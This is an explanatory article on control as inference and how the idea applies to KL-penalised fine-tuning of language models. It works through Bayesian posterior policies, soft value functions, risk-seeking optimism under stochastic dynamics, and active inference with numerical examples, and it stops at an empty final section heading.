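# Treating alignment as probabilistic inference, and what this leaves out about agency

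## The idea that good behaviour can be computed as a Bayesian update

Control as inference is an approach in control theory and machine learning that treats choosing good actions as a probability problem. The usual approach is to search for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Control as inference instead starts with a probability distribution over everything a system might do, supposes that what it does will turn out well, and derives the behaviour using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Researchers developed the idea for planning and robot control, mostly in the 2000s. In 2022, researchers used it again to explain how developers align language models, that is, how they train them to answer the way people want.

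Suppose someone asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model can produce only three answers. A scoring rule gives each answer a reward. We can treat that reward as evidence that the answer is "good", with the probability of counting as good rising exponentially with the reward.

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Chance of counting as good | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
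| Vague | 60% | −2 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Right but muddled | 30% | −1 | 0.37 | 38% |
| Right and clear | 10% | 0 | 1 | 34% |

Each entry in the last column is the answer's starting probability multiplied by its chance of counting as good, rescaled so that the column adds up to one. On this account, the fine-tuned model is the old model updated on the information that its answer is good. The best answer does not end up the most probable, because its starting probability was low.

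### The terms

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The 60, 30 and 10 per cent in the table are a very small policy. A real language model's policy gives the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. A trajectory is one complete run of actions and what follows them, such as a whole game of chess, or an answer from its first token to its last. Reward is the score for an action or a result, and the return is the total reward of a trajectory. A delivery robot that loses a point a minute and takes nine minutes has a return of −9.

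The dynamics are the probabilities of the environment's possible responses to an action. Adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so those dynamics are deterministic. The dynamics are stochastic for a roll of the dice or a web search whose results change from hour to hour.

Bayes' rule needs an event to update on, and reward is a number, not an event. The way round this is to invent one. Write $x$ for an answer, $r(x)$ for its reward, and $O$ for the optimality variable, a made-up yes-or-no event whose probability rises exponentially with reward:

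$$p(x \mid O=1) = \frac{p(O=1 \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(O=1)}, \qquad p(O=1 \mid x) = \exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the prior, the distribution before the evidence (60, 30 and 10 per cent), and $p(x \mid O=1)$ is the posterior, the distribution after it (28, 38 and 34). Rewards must not exceed zero, or the exponential would not be a probability. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards can ensure this without changing the posterior, because the constant cancels in the division. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 would therefore have produced the same last column.

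The temperature β sets how strongly reward moves the posterior from the prior. The table uses β = 1. At β = 0.5 the three answers get 7, 27 and 66 per cent, and as β shrinks towards zero nearly all the probability goes to the clear answer. An answer with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the value of β.

Finally, KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

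$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0.30 nats from the posterior in the table to the prior and 0.27 nats in the other direction, so the order matters.

### Where a language model gets its prior and its reward

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's parameters to give more probability to each token that actually came next in a very large collection of text. The result is already a policy, although training has not yet used a reward. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

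The next stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy based on scores for its outputs. With human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Fan (2026) points out in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that training on checkable results, such as whether an answer is correct, has the same mathematical form and differs only in the source of the reward.

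A policy trained on reward alone could drift a long way from its starting point as it maximises a flawed score. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence of the new policy from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the penalty helps keep training stable when the reward model is noisy or wrong. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as carrying fluency, instruction-following and a prior over reasonable responses. "Prior" is meant in the Bayesian sense here, because the best possible policy under the penalised objective is the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward, as in the sky example.

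### From control theory to language models

These ideas predate language models. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) traces the link between control and inference back to linear-quadratic control, a textbook problem that is mathematically the same as Kalman smoothing, which estimates a path from noisy measurements. Work on decision diagrams from 1988 onwards supplied the invented event. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* recounts that the key was to replace utility with a random "success event" whose probability is proportional to the utility.

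In 2005, Hilbert Kappen's *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* showed that for one class of noisy control problems, the hard nonlinear equation behind the optimal solution becomes linear after a change of variables. A program can then estimate the solution by simulating random paths. A year later, Emanuel Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* presented a similar result for discrete problems. In these problems, a system moves between states at random when left alone. A controller may change the odds, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the new odds and the old. Todorov interprets this as an expected penalty, where the controller sets a penalty for every possible next state and incurs the one for the state that occurs. The best policy multiplies the uncontrolled probability of each next state by an exponential of how good that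 state is, then rescales. This is the same calculation as in the table, with the system's uncontrolled behaviour as the prior.

In *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, Toussaint and Storkey (2006) turned planning into inference by making the probability of the success event proportional to reward, rather than exponential in it, and then looking for the policy that makes success most likely. Maximising the likelihood of success is then exactly the same as maximising the expected discounted return. However, the policy is no longer the posterior from one application of Bayes' rule, but a parameter that an algorithm improves round by round. "Planning as inference" has therefore never been a single construction, and using an exponential in the optimality variable is a choice that affects the result.

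In 2009, Kappen, Gómez and Opper combined several of these strands by writing the entire control cost as a KL divergence. One of their examples shows the effect of the temperature, β. Two hunters move on a five-by-five grid with a hare in each corner and a stag in the middle. The stag is worth far more than a hare, but catching it takes both hunters. Without control, they walk at random. With the same grid and payoffs, the optimal policy at β = 10 stays near the random walk and each hunter takes a hare, while at β = 0.1 reward dominates and they go for the stag together.

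*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same exponential form to infer, from people's observed behaviour, the reward that would explain it. It assumed that routes with equal reward are equally likely and that routes with higher reward are exponentially more likely, and fitted this model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route matched on average 79 per cent of the distance driven, against 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route. The study treated the result of each choice of road as certain. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) reworked the method for settings with random outcomes, where a driver's choice cannot depend on chance events that have not happened yet.

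*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is a tutorial that brings together closely related work by Todorov, Kappen, Toussaint and Ziebart, which had gone by several names. Its framework is a graphical model with an optimality variable at every time step. Levine notes that inference in this model is exactly equivalent to a softened form of reinforcement learning when the dynamics are deterministic. When they are stochastic, the equivalence requires variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest member of a restricted family of distributions.

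*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) next applied this idea to language models. Developers were already using the KL penalty, but Korbak and colleagues thought its motivation was not widely understood. They argued that the penalty turns reward maximisation into approximating a posterior, with the pretrained model as the prior. They also suggested that reinforcement learning is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models.

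### Two things the claim can mean

That further step needs care, because "this model is a posterior" can be a claim about either an objective or a model.

As a claim about an objective, the idea that good behaviour can be computed as a Bayesian update is a mathematical identity, so no training run can refute it. For a given reference model, reward and temperature β, the posterior is the policy with the highest average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. In the sky example, with β = 1, the unchanged reference model has an average reward of −1.5 and no penalty, for a total of −1.5. A policy that always gives the clear answer has a perfect reward of 0 but a penalty of 2.30 nats, for a total of −2.30. The posterior's total is −1.23, and no other mixture of the three answers does better. Fan proves the general result under mild conditions, mainly that β is positive,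 that rewards have an upper limit, and that the new policy uses only answers the reference model could already produce.

The Bayesian identity can be read as a description of a trained model. On this reading, the actual network that training produced assigns roughly the posterior's probabilities, so it can be thought of as the reference model plus some evidence. Someone might then conclude that the model is only a reweighted predictor of text and pursues nothing. The identity does not establish any of these steps, so each needs separate support.

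Suppose training on the sky question ends with the clear answer at 97 per cent, the muddled one at 2 and the vague one at 1. The average reward is almost perfect, so an engineer who watched only that number would think training had gone well. Yet the penalised total is about −2.15, which is worse than not training at all. The identity still holds, but the model is far from the posterior. This is a toy example, but real training could also miss the posterior. The statistical review treats proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that dominated early large-scale training on human feedback, as a way to solve the objective approximately. Fan likewise limits the equivalence to the target distribution and does not claim that practical algorithms reach it.

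A deeper worry is whether the result is really a posterior. In ordinary Bayesian inference the evidence is something that happened, such as a positive test, but the optimality variable is never observed, and its probability is the reward written in another form. In *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, Ortega (2026) argues that the update is literal only if the thing updated on is a genuine random variable inside one fixed probability model that also contains the prior. A KL-penalised objective does not guarantee this by itself, and Ortega argues that in general it produces updates that are "posterior-like". He also shows that even in the literal case the posterior determines only how rewards differ between the options in a given context, not their absolute level, which is the constant that cancelled earlier.

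The Bayesian reading still yields a strong prediction, which a model can fail to meet. If a trained model is the posterior, training must have raised the odds of the clear answer against the vague one by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, because their rewards differ by 2.

So whoever hears that some trained model is a posterior has a handful of questions to ask.

- Does the policy count on luck? To suppose success in a random world is also to suppose that the dice fall well, and Levine shows that exact inference can then favour reckless gambles. Training a model only on its successful attempts may bring in the same fault.
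- What happens to the agent's ignorance? An agent may be unsure how its environment works and able to find out, and an update on success need not give any value to finding out.
- Did training come near the posterior, or did it stop early, or collapse onto a few answers?
- What does closeness to the reference model rule out? A small KL divergence is a statement about averages, while the harm may lie in rare cases.
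- Does the picture survive when the model acts over many steps, with tools and an environment that responds, instead of writing one answer?

A model could pass every check on the list and still leave open the question of agency, which is whether the model is goal-directed. A goal-directed system chooses actions because of the outcomes they bring about, and changes its actions when different ones would bring about those outcomes. A posterior specifies how probable each action is, but not whether the process that produces those probabilities is goal-directed.

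## How to derive a policy from a reward by inference

The sky example had one choice and one reward. Most tasks take several steps, and an early action matters largely because of what it makes possible later. Levine's tutorial extends the update on success to these tasks. The extended update produces a policy for every step from the rewards and a model of how the environment responds.

### A chain with optimality variables

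At step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, whose probability depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. One can draw this as a graphical model, a diagram in which each node is a random variable and each arrow is a direct dependence. This model doesn't include reward, so nothing in it favours one action over another. Levine therefore adds an optimality variable $O_t$ at every step, which is true with probability $\exp(r(s_t,a_t)/\beta)$, as in the sky example.

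These variables do the job that radar readings do when an engineer reconstructs the path of an aircraft. The engineer infers the path from the readings. Here we infer the actions from the supposition that every step went well. Writing $\tau$ for a trajectory of $T$ steps, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

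The bracket is the probability of the trajectory before conditioning on success. It includes the action prior $p(a_t\mid s_t)$, which is how likely each action was before that conditioning. The other factor is the exponential of the return, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

With deterministic dynamics, every possible transition has probability one, so only the action prior is left in the bracket. If that prior is uniform, trajectories with the same return are equally probable, and an extra β of return makes a trajectory $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as probable.

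### Working backwards from the last step

A distribution over whole trajectories is not yet a policy. A policy needs the probability of each action now, given the current state, and listing every trajectory to find it soon becomes hopeless: ten actions over twenty steps already make $10^{20}$ of them. The standard remedy is to pass "messages" backwards along the chain. Let $m_t(s,a)$ be the probability that all steps from $t$ to the end are optimal, given that the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $m_t(s)$ be the same probability before it has picked an action. With deterministic dynamics, where $s'$ is the state that follows,

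$$m_t(s,a)=\exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)\,m_{t+1}(s'),\qquad m_t(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,m_t(s,a).$$

The calculation starts after the last step, where the message is 1 because nothing remains to go wrong. One more use of Bayes' rule turns the messages into the policy:

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a\mid s)\,m_t(s,a)}{m_t(s)}.$$

Once the current state is known, the optimality of earlier steps does not affect the choice of what to do next.

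Taking logarithms makes the link with ordinary reinforcement learning visible. Define $Q_t(s,a)=\beta\log m_t(s,a)$ and $V_t(s)=\beta\log m_t(s)$. Then

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s'),\qquad V_t(s)=\beta\log\sum_a p(a\mid s)\exp\big(Q_t(s,a)/\beta\big).$$

Standard methods use the same first equation, the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. They differ in the second equation, where they set the value of a state to the value of its best action. The formula above uses a soft maximum instead, which is why $Q$ and $V$ are called soft value functions. It approaches the ordinary maximum as β shrinks towards zero, and the average over the action prior as β grows.

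### A two-step example

Suppose the delivery robot that loses a point a minute has to choose a corridor and then a door. The north corridor takes 1 minute and ends at two doors. One door takes 1 minute, and the other leads the long way round and takes 9. The south corridor takes 2 minutes, and both doors at its end take 1 minute. The action prior gives the two options equal probability at each step.

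With β = 2, the calculation starts at the doors and works back to the corridors. At the end of the north corridor, the messages are exp(−1/2) = 0.607 for the quick door and exp(−9/2) = 0.011 for the slow one, which average 0.309. At the end of the south corridor, both are 0.607, and so is their average. The message for going north is therefore exp(−1/2) × 0.309 = 0.187, and the message for going south is exp(−2/2) × 0.607 = 0.223. The robot sets out north with probability 0.187/(0.187 + 0.223), or 46 per cent, and south with probability 54 per cent. If it goes north, it takes the quick door 98 per cent of the time.

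| Route | Return | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, quick door | −2 | 44.8% | 78.7% |
| North, slow door | −10 | 0.8% | almost 0 |
| South, first door | −3 | 27.2% | 10.7% |
| South, second door | −3 | 27.2% | 10.7% |

The fastest route is the most probable single route at both temperatures, but at β = 2 the robot goes south more often than north. With an ordinary maximum, the end of the north corridor would have a value of −1, because the quick door is right there. Its soft value at β = 2 is −2.35, because a policy this random might take the slow door. The end of the south corridor has a value of −1 at any temperature, because no choice there can go wrong. At β = 0.5 the value of the north end rises to −1.35, and the robot goes north 79 per cent of the time.

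Picking the most probable trajectory therefore solves a different problem from sampling from the posterior. Levine notes that, with deterministic dynamics and a uniform prior, the most probable trajectory is the answer to an ordinary planning problem.

### The objective behind the posterior

That problem has a simple form when the dynamics are deterministic. The entropy of a policy in a state, $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, measures how random its choice is. It is zero for a certain choice and 0.69 nats for an even choice between two actions. Let $q$ be the distribution over trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces. Its KL divergence from the posterior is the average of $\log q(\tau)$ minus the average of the posterior's log probability. The first of these is minus the policy's total entropy, since the environment adds no randomness of its own. With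 a uniform prior, the second is the average return divided by β, minus a constant. Multiplying through by β gives

$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)\big)=C-\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the posterior is exactly the policy with the highest expected reward plus β times entropy. Training a policy on this sum is called maximum entropy reinforcement learning. It is also the KL-penalised objective from the sky example with a uniform reference model, because the divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy.

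In the robot example with β = 2, the posterior has a higher total of return plus β times entropy than either always taking the fastest route or choosing at random throughout. The posterior has an average return of −2.61 and an entropy of 1.11 nats, for a total of −0.39. Always taking the fastest route has a return of −2 and no entropy, for a total of −2. Choosing at random has an average return of −4.5 and an entropy of 1.39 nats, for a total of −1.73.

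Two common techniques resemble this objective but differ from it. In Boltzmann exploration, an algorithm learns ordinary values using the hard maximum, then picks actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those values. The robot's values are −2 for north and −3 for south, so at β = 2 it would go north 62 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent under the posterior. Entropy regularisation rewards randomness in the states that the policy visits. Levine points out that it generally does not steer the policy towards states where acting randomly will lose little reward. The posterior does, which is why it favours south for our robot. A policy can therefore be random, and favour high-reward actions exponentially, without being the posterior for its task.

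### What the designer has to choose

The derivation needs several inputs that Bayes' rule does not supply, including an action prior. Levine uses a uniform prior, which suits a designer with no view about which actions are sensible, but it depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the list has "north, keeping left" and "north, keeping right" as separate actions with the same effect, the robot's probability of going north at β = 2 rises from 46 to 63 per cent, with no change to the building. An informed prior avoids this and can encode a great deal of knowledge, as a pretrained language model does, but it can also encode bad habits. If the prior reflects the robot's past habit of going north nine times in ten, the posterior probability of going north at β = 2 is still 88 per cent.

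Levine treats the uniform prior as no real restriction, because a designer can include any other prior by adding β times its logarithm to the reward. This is convenient for proofs, but it also means that someone judging a finished policy can't tell from its behaviour alone what came from the prior and what came from the reward. The same behaviour may be the posterior from an informed prior and one reward, or from a uniform prior and a different reward.

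The temperature β sets how much reward the designer will give up for variety. It adds no generality, since dividing every reward by β has the same effect. A low β makes sense when the reward can be trusted and only the best behaviour is acceptable. A higher β is easiest to justify when the reward leaves part of the behaviour unspecified. Levine describes a four-legged robot whose reward depended only on its speed. Standard reinforcement learning produced a policy that ran in an arbitrary direction, while the optimal maximum entropy policy runs in all directions with equal probability, which makes it a better starting point for later training on a particular direction. Levine also reports that robots trained with maximum entropy methods handled unexpected disturbances well, though in 2018 there was no detailed theory of why.

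The direction of the KL divergence matters when the policy cannot match the posterior exactly. In Levine's example, the action is a single number, reward is high at −1 and +1 and low at 0, and the policy can have only one peak. Minimising the divergence from the posterior to the policy requires the policy to cover every action that is likely under the posterior. The best single peak is then at 0, the worst action available. Minimising the divergence from the policy to the posterior penalises actions that are unlikely under the posterior, so the policy peaks at only one of −1 and +1.

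Reinforcement learning uses the direction from policy to posterior, and the example shows why one would want it. But the opposite direction is attractive in practice because it turns training into imitation of good samples, which is simple and stable. With this direction, a policy flexible enough to have two peaks would also keep both. If the policy can represent the posterior exactly, both directions have the same optimum, and the choice affects only how training reaches it.

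Finally, the designer can compute the posterior exactly or approximate it. Exact inference suits small problems with known dynamics, like the robot's, where it takes only a few sums and products. Variational inference suits other problems. It maximises a lower bound on the log probability that every step is optimal, and it lets the designer restrict the policy to a neural network, for example, or to a rule that sees only part of the state. In the robot example at β = 2, both steps count as optimal with probability 0.205 if the robot follows the prior. The bound reaches the logarithm of that number, −1.58, only if the policy is the posterior. The two approaches therefore agree in this example, provided that the restricted set of policies includes the posterior. Under stochastic dynamics they can give different policies, because only variational inference can hold the dynamics fixed.

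### Why the exponential is a choice

Bayes' rule requires a probability of success for each action, which can come from any increasing function that maps rewards to numbers between 0 and 1. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) sets up the problem with a general function of this kind and obtains a standard algorithm as the special case where the function is exponential.

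The posterior depends on which function is applied to the reward. In the earlier example of three answers about the sky, with the same prior and the same rewards of −2, −1 and 0, replacing the exponential with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-r})$, changes the posterior from 28, 38 and 34 per cent to 35, 40 and 25 per cent. Adding 10 to every reward still leaves the exponential posterior unchanged, but it moves the logistic one almost back to the prior, because every answer is then nearly certain to count as good.

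The best argument for the exponential is that it suits a designer who cares about total reward and regards its zero point as arbitrary. Among increasing functions, only exponentials make the posterior depend solely on differences in reward. They are also the only ones for which the product of the per-step probabilities depends solely on the return, regardless of how the rewards are distributed across steps. These properties give the designer good reason to use an exponential, but that reason comes from what the designer cares about, not from probability theory.

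Some papers use alternatives to the exponential. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), a study of exploration when rewards drift over time, uses the logistic function and derives the exponential version alongside it. The exponential gives simpler, exact formulas for that problem, but it exceeds one for positive rewards, and the resulting rule violates a requirement that the study proves for the best exploration bonus. *Follow the Winners* (2026) replaces the exponential of the return with a polynomial weight based on how a trajectory ranks among a set of samples. Another option is to replace graded success with an event that either happens or doesn't, such as the parcel arriving, and condition on that. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats this method as closely related to the exponential construction but not an instance of it.

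The optimality variable, which represents a success event that nobody observes, is optional. Levine shows that one can delete it and multiply each trajectory's probability directly by the exponentiated reward, as Ziebart did, without changing the calculations. Rewards can then be positive, because the exponentiated reward no longer has to be a probability.

### The algorithms it led to

The best-known early method was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes. In terms of the graphical model, it treated the optimality variables as true in every demonstration and learned the reward that set their probability. Each round of learning had to solve for the soft values again, so large problems took a lot of computation.

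Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) applied soft values to robotics and other continuous control tasks with soft actor-critic. An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy (the actor) and an estimate of how good its actions are (the critic). In soft actor-critic, neural networks estimate the soft values, and the actor learns to match their exponentials. Levine observes that the variational derivation suggests this approach when neither the messages nor the policy can be represented exactly.

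Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues published in the same year, alternates between two steps. It gives better sampled actions more weight, then trains the policy to imitate the weighted sample while limiting its KL divergence from the previous policy. The prior changes because each round starts from the result of the last one. In the sky example, two full updates at β = 1, with the first posterior as the prior for the second, give the same result as one update at β = 0.5, and further rounds push nearly all the probability onto the clear answer. Although every round is a Bayesian update, the final policy may be far from the posterior defined by the original prior and the stated temperature. Anyone who claims that a trained policy is a posterior therefore has to state which prior they mean and whether it stayed fixed during training.

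### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, has no separate reward. Instead, the designer writes preferences into the model as a prior over outcomes. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) treats this prior as proportional to exponentiated reward. The agent then scores each plan by its expected free energy, where lower is better. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) uses a version of the score that adds risk (how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones) to ambiguity (how uncertain the observations in those states would be) and subtracts novelty (how much the plan is expected to reveal about unknown features of the environment). A plan can therefore score well because it gains information. Nuijten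 and de Vries tested this in a maze with a cue that showed which of two places held the reward. Two planners without the information terms never visited the cue in 100 runs. A planner with them, using the same family of approximate posteriors, visited it every time and got the best outcome in 98 runs.

Researchers disagree about whether the information terms follow from inference. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, derive them by ordinary variational inference after adding "epistemic priors", which favour informative situations, to the model. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, concludes that expected free energy introduces no new principle. But these priors depend on the posterior they help to determine, and when Nuijten and colleagues rewrite them as explicit terms in the objective, they show that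 inference on preferences alone contains none of these terms. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, objects that the usual formula for expected free energy is not the expected value of a variational free energy. Its standard derivation rests on two approximations that together make future states and observations independent, which would make the information gain zero. The algebra on both sides supports the conclusion that the information terms come from inference only after the designer has put them into the model, as is also true of the exponential. The designer must also choose how much they count, because the core theory does not fix an exchange rate between information and reward, as Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) point out in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*.

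## How to tell whether an inferred policy counts on luck

Nothing in the delivery robot's building was random, so the backward messages never had to allow for chance. In most real environments wheels slip and lifts arrive late. When several states can follow an action, the probability that everything goes well from that action onwards is an average over them:

$$m_t(s,a)=\exp\big(r(s,a)/\beta\big)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,m_{t+1}(s').$$

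Taking β times the logarithm, as before, gives the value of an action under exact inference:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp\big(V_{t+1}(s')/\beta\big)\big].$$

Reinforcement learning ordinarily uses the plain average of the next state's value:

$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

Each of these equations is a backup, meaning that it carries value back from later states to earlier ones. For the same next-state values, the exact-inference backup is never lower than the ordinary one, and the two are equal only when every possible next state has the same value. Levine points out that a single outcome with a very high value can dominate the exact-inference backup, even when other outcomes are likely and terrible. This effect strengthens as β shrinks, and the backup approaches the value of the best possible next state, however improbable. As β grows,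 the backup approaches the plain average.

### A sure payoff against a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions that are equally likely under the prior. The sure action gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.4. An agent that cares about its average reward should choose the sure action.

At β = 1, exact inference gives the sure action a weight of exp(1) = 2.72. The gamble's weight is 0.1 × exp(5) + 0.9 × exp(−1) = 14.84 + 0.33 = 15.17, so the agent gambles with probability 15.17/(15.17 + 2.72), or 85 per cent. Winning accounts for 14.84 of the gamble's 15.17, so the posterior probability of winning, given that the agent gambles, is 98 per cent, although the real chance is one in ten. Under the ordinary backup, the gamble's weight is exp(−0.4) = 0.67, and the agent gambles 20 per cent of the time.

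| β | Backup | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling | Chance of winning used in the calculation | Average payoff in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact inference | 2.72 | 85% | 98% | −0.19 |
| 1 | Ordinary | −0.40 | 20% | 10% | 0.72 |
| 10 | Exact inference | −0.21 | 47.0% | 17% | 0.34 |
| 10 | Ordinary | −0.40 | 46.5% | 10% | 0.35 |

An agent choosing at random would average 0.30, so at β = 1, updating on success produces a policy that does worse than the prior.

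Counting runs shows where this comes from. Suppose we subtract 5 from every payoff, so that the exponentials are valid probabilities, and let the agent choose at random 2,000 times. It takes the sure action about 1,000 times, and about 18 of those runs count as successes. It gambles the other 1,000 times. It wins about 100 of those gambles, which all count as successes, and loses about 900, of which about 2 count. So about 102 of the 120 or so successful runs are gambles, and nearly all of those are wins. The posterior describes the successful runs accurately, but it is a poor guide to choosing an action because almost all of the 900 losing gambles are missing from those runs. A model that learns by imitating successful attempts can have the same problem.

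At β = 10 the two policies differ by only half a percentage point. This is partly because the optimism has shrunk, with the gamble's value now close to its true average, and partly because rewards at this temperature barely move either policy away from the even prior.

Lowering β is more troubling, because here it moves the posterior away from the policy that earns the most reward, whereas in a deterministic environment it moves the posterior closer. Once β falls below about 2.1, exact inference makes the gamble the more probable action. At β = 0.5 the agent gambles 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent under the ordinary backup.

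Repeating the update doesn't remove the optimism either. If the posterior policy at β = 1 becomes the prior for a second round, with the real odds unchanged, the agent gambles 97 per cent of the time. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025) show why more rounds cannot help in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*. Repeatedly solving a KL-penalised problem leads back to the underlying unpenalised problem, and if that problem is sensitive to risk, the policy that the rounds approach is too.

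### The update also changes the dynamics

Bayes' rule revises the probability of everything uncertain in the model, which includes the agent's actions and also what the environment does in response. Given success from the next step onwards, the probability of each next state becomes

$$p(s'\mid s,a,O_{t+1:T}=1)=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\exp\big(V_{t+1}(s')/\beta\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp\big(V_{t+1}(s')/\beta\big)\big]}.$$

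This has the same form as the formula for the policy, but it applies to chance outcomes instead of the agent's actions. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the result as an assumption that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. If the starting state is uncertain, the update also makes better starting states more probable.

On Levine's reading of the formula, exact inference is equivalent to letting the agent choose its actions and also change the dynamics, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the true dynamics. In the gamble at β = 1, raising the chance of winning from 10 to 98 per cent lifts the average payoff to 4.87 and incurs a penalty of 2.15 nats. The difference is 2.72, exactly the value that the backup gave the gamble. *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) likewise describes an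 agent that accepts the penalty whenever the gain in return is large enough. The policy is computed using the improved odds, but the odds in the environment are unchanged. This is the optimism bias, and it makes the policy risk-seeking, meaning that it prefers some gambles to sure payoffs at least as large as their average.

The same calculation can be realistic if the agent sets the odds. Todorov's controller does, so it can bring about the improved distribution. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, describe standard KL control as risk-neutral. Their equivalence requires the control and the noise to act on the system through the same channels, as when a motor pushes a vehicle along the same axis as the wind. Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*,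 caution that agents cannot in general choose transition probabilities freely. To tell whether a formula with updated odds is optimistic, one therefore has to know whether anyone could have changed those odds.

### Levine's correction

Levine's remedy is to consider only trajectory distributions in which the starting state and every transition keep their true probabilities, so only the policy can change. Among these, he looks for the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from itself to the posterior. The true dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel, leaving the objective from the deterministic case, which is expected reward plus β times entropy. Working backwards from the last step then gives an ordinary average over next states, but still a soft maximum over actions, because the agent controls its actions.

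This is called structured variational inference because the restriction preserves part of the model's structure. When Levine first introduces the fix, before making this connection, he admits that it is "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the convenient framework of graphical models.

The variational bound could equal the log probability of success for the robot, but it generally can't when chance is involved. In the gamble at β = 1, again with 5 subtracted from every payoff, the log probability of success under the prior is −2.81, and the best bound with the true dynamics is −4.47. The gap of 1.66 nats is the KL divergence from the corrected trajectory distribution to the posterior, and no policy can make it smaller. The corrected policy is therefore not the posterior policy, so anyone who says that a trained agent "is a posterior" in a random environment has to specify which of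 the two they mean.

Fixing the dynamics is also not enough, because the direction of the KL divergence now determines whether the agent gambles. When a policy could match the posterior exactly, the direction affected only how training reached that match. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Optimism*, compare the two directions with the true dynamics in place. Minimising the divergence from the policy's trajectories to the posterior gives Levine's risk-neutral objective. Minimising it from the posterior to the policy's trajectories brings back the risk-seeking policy, because this fit copies the actions that are common in the posterior, and 85 per cent of those are gambles.

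The correction also has a drawback. Granados and colleagues report that methods with fixed dynamics can produce overly random policies, and the corrected agent in the example still gambles a fifth of the time, although gambling is plainly worse. With the correction, lowering β does help, since it moves the policy towards the sure action.

### Is the correction still inference?

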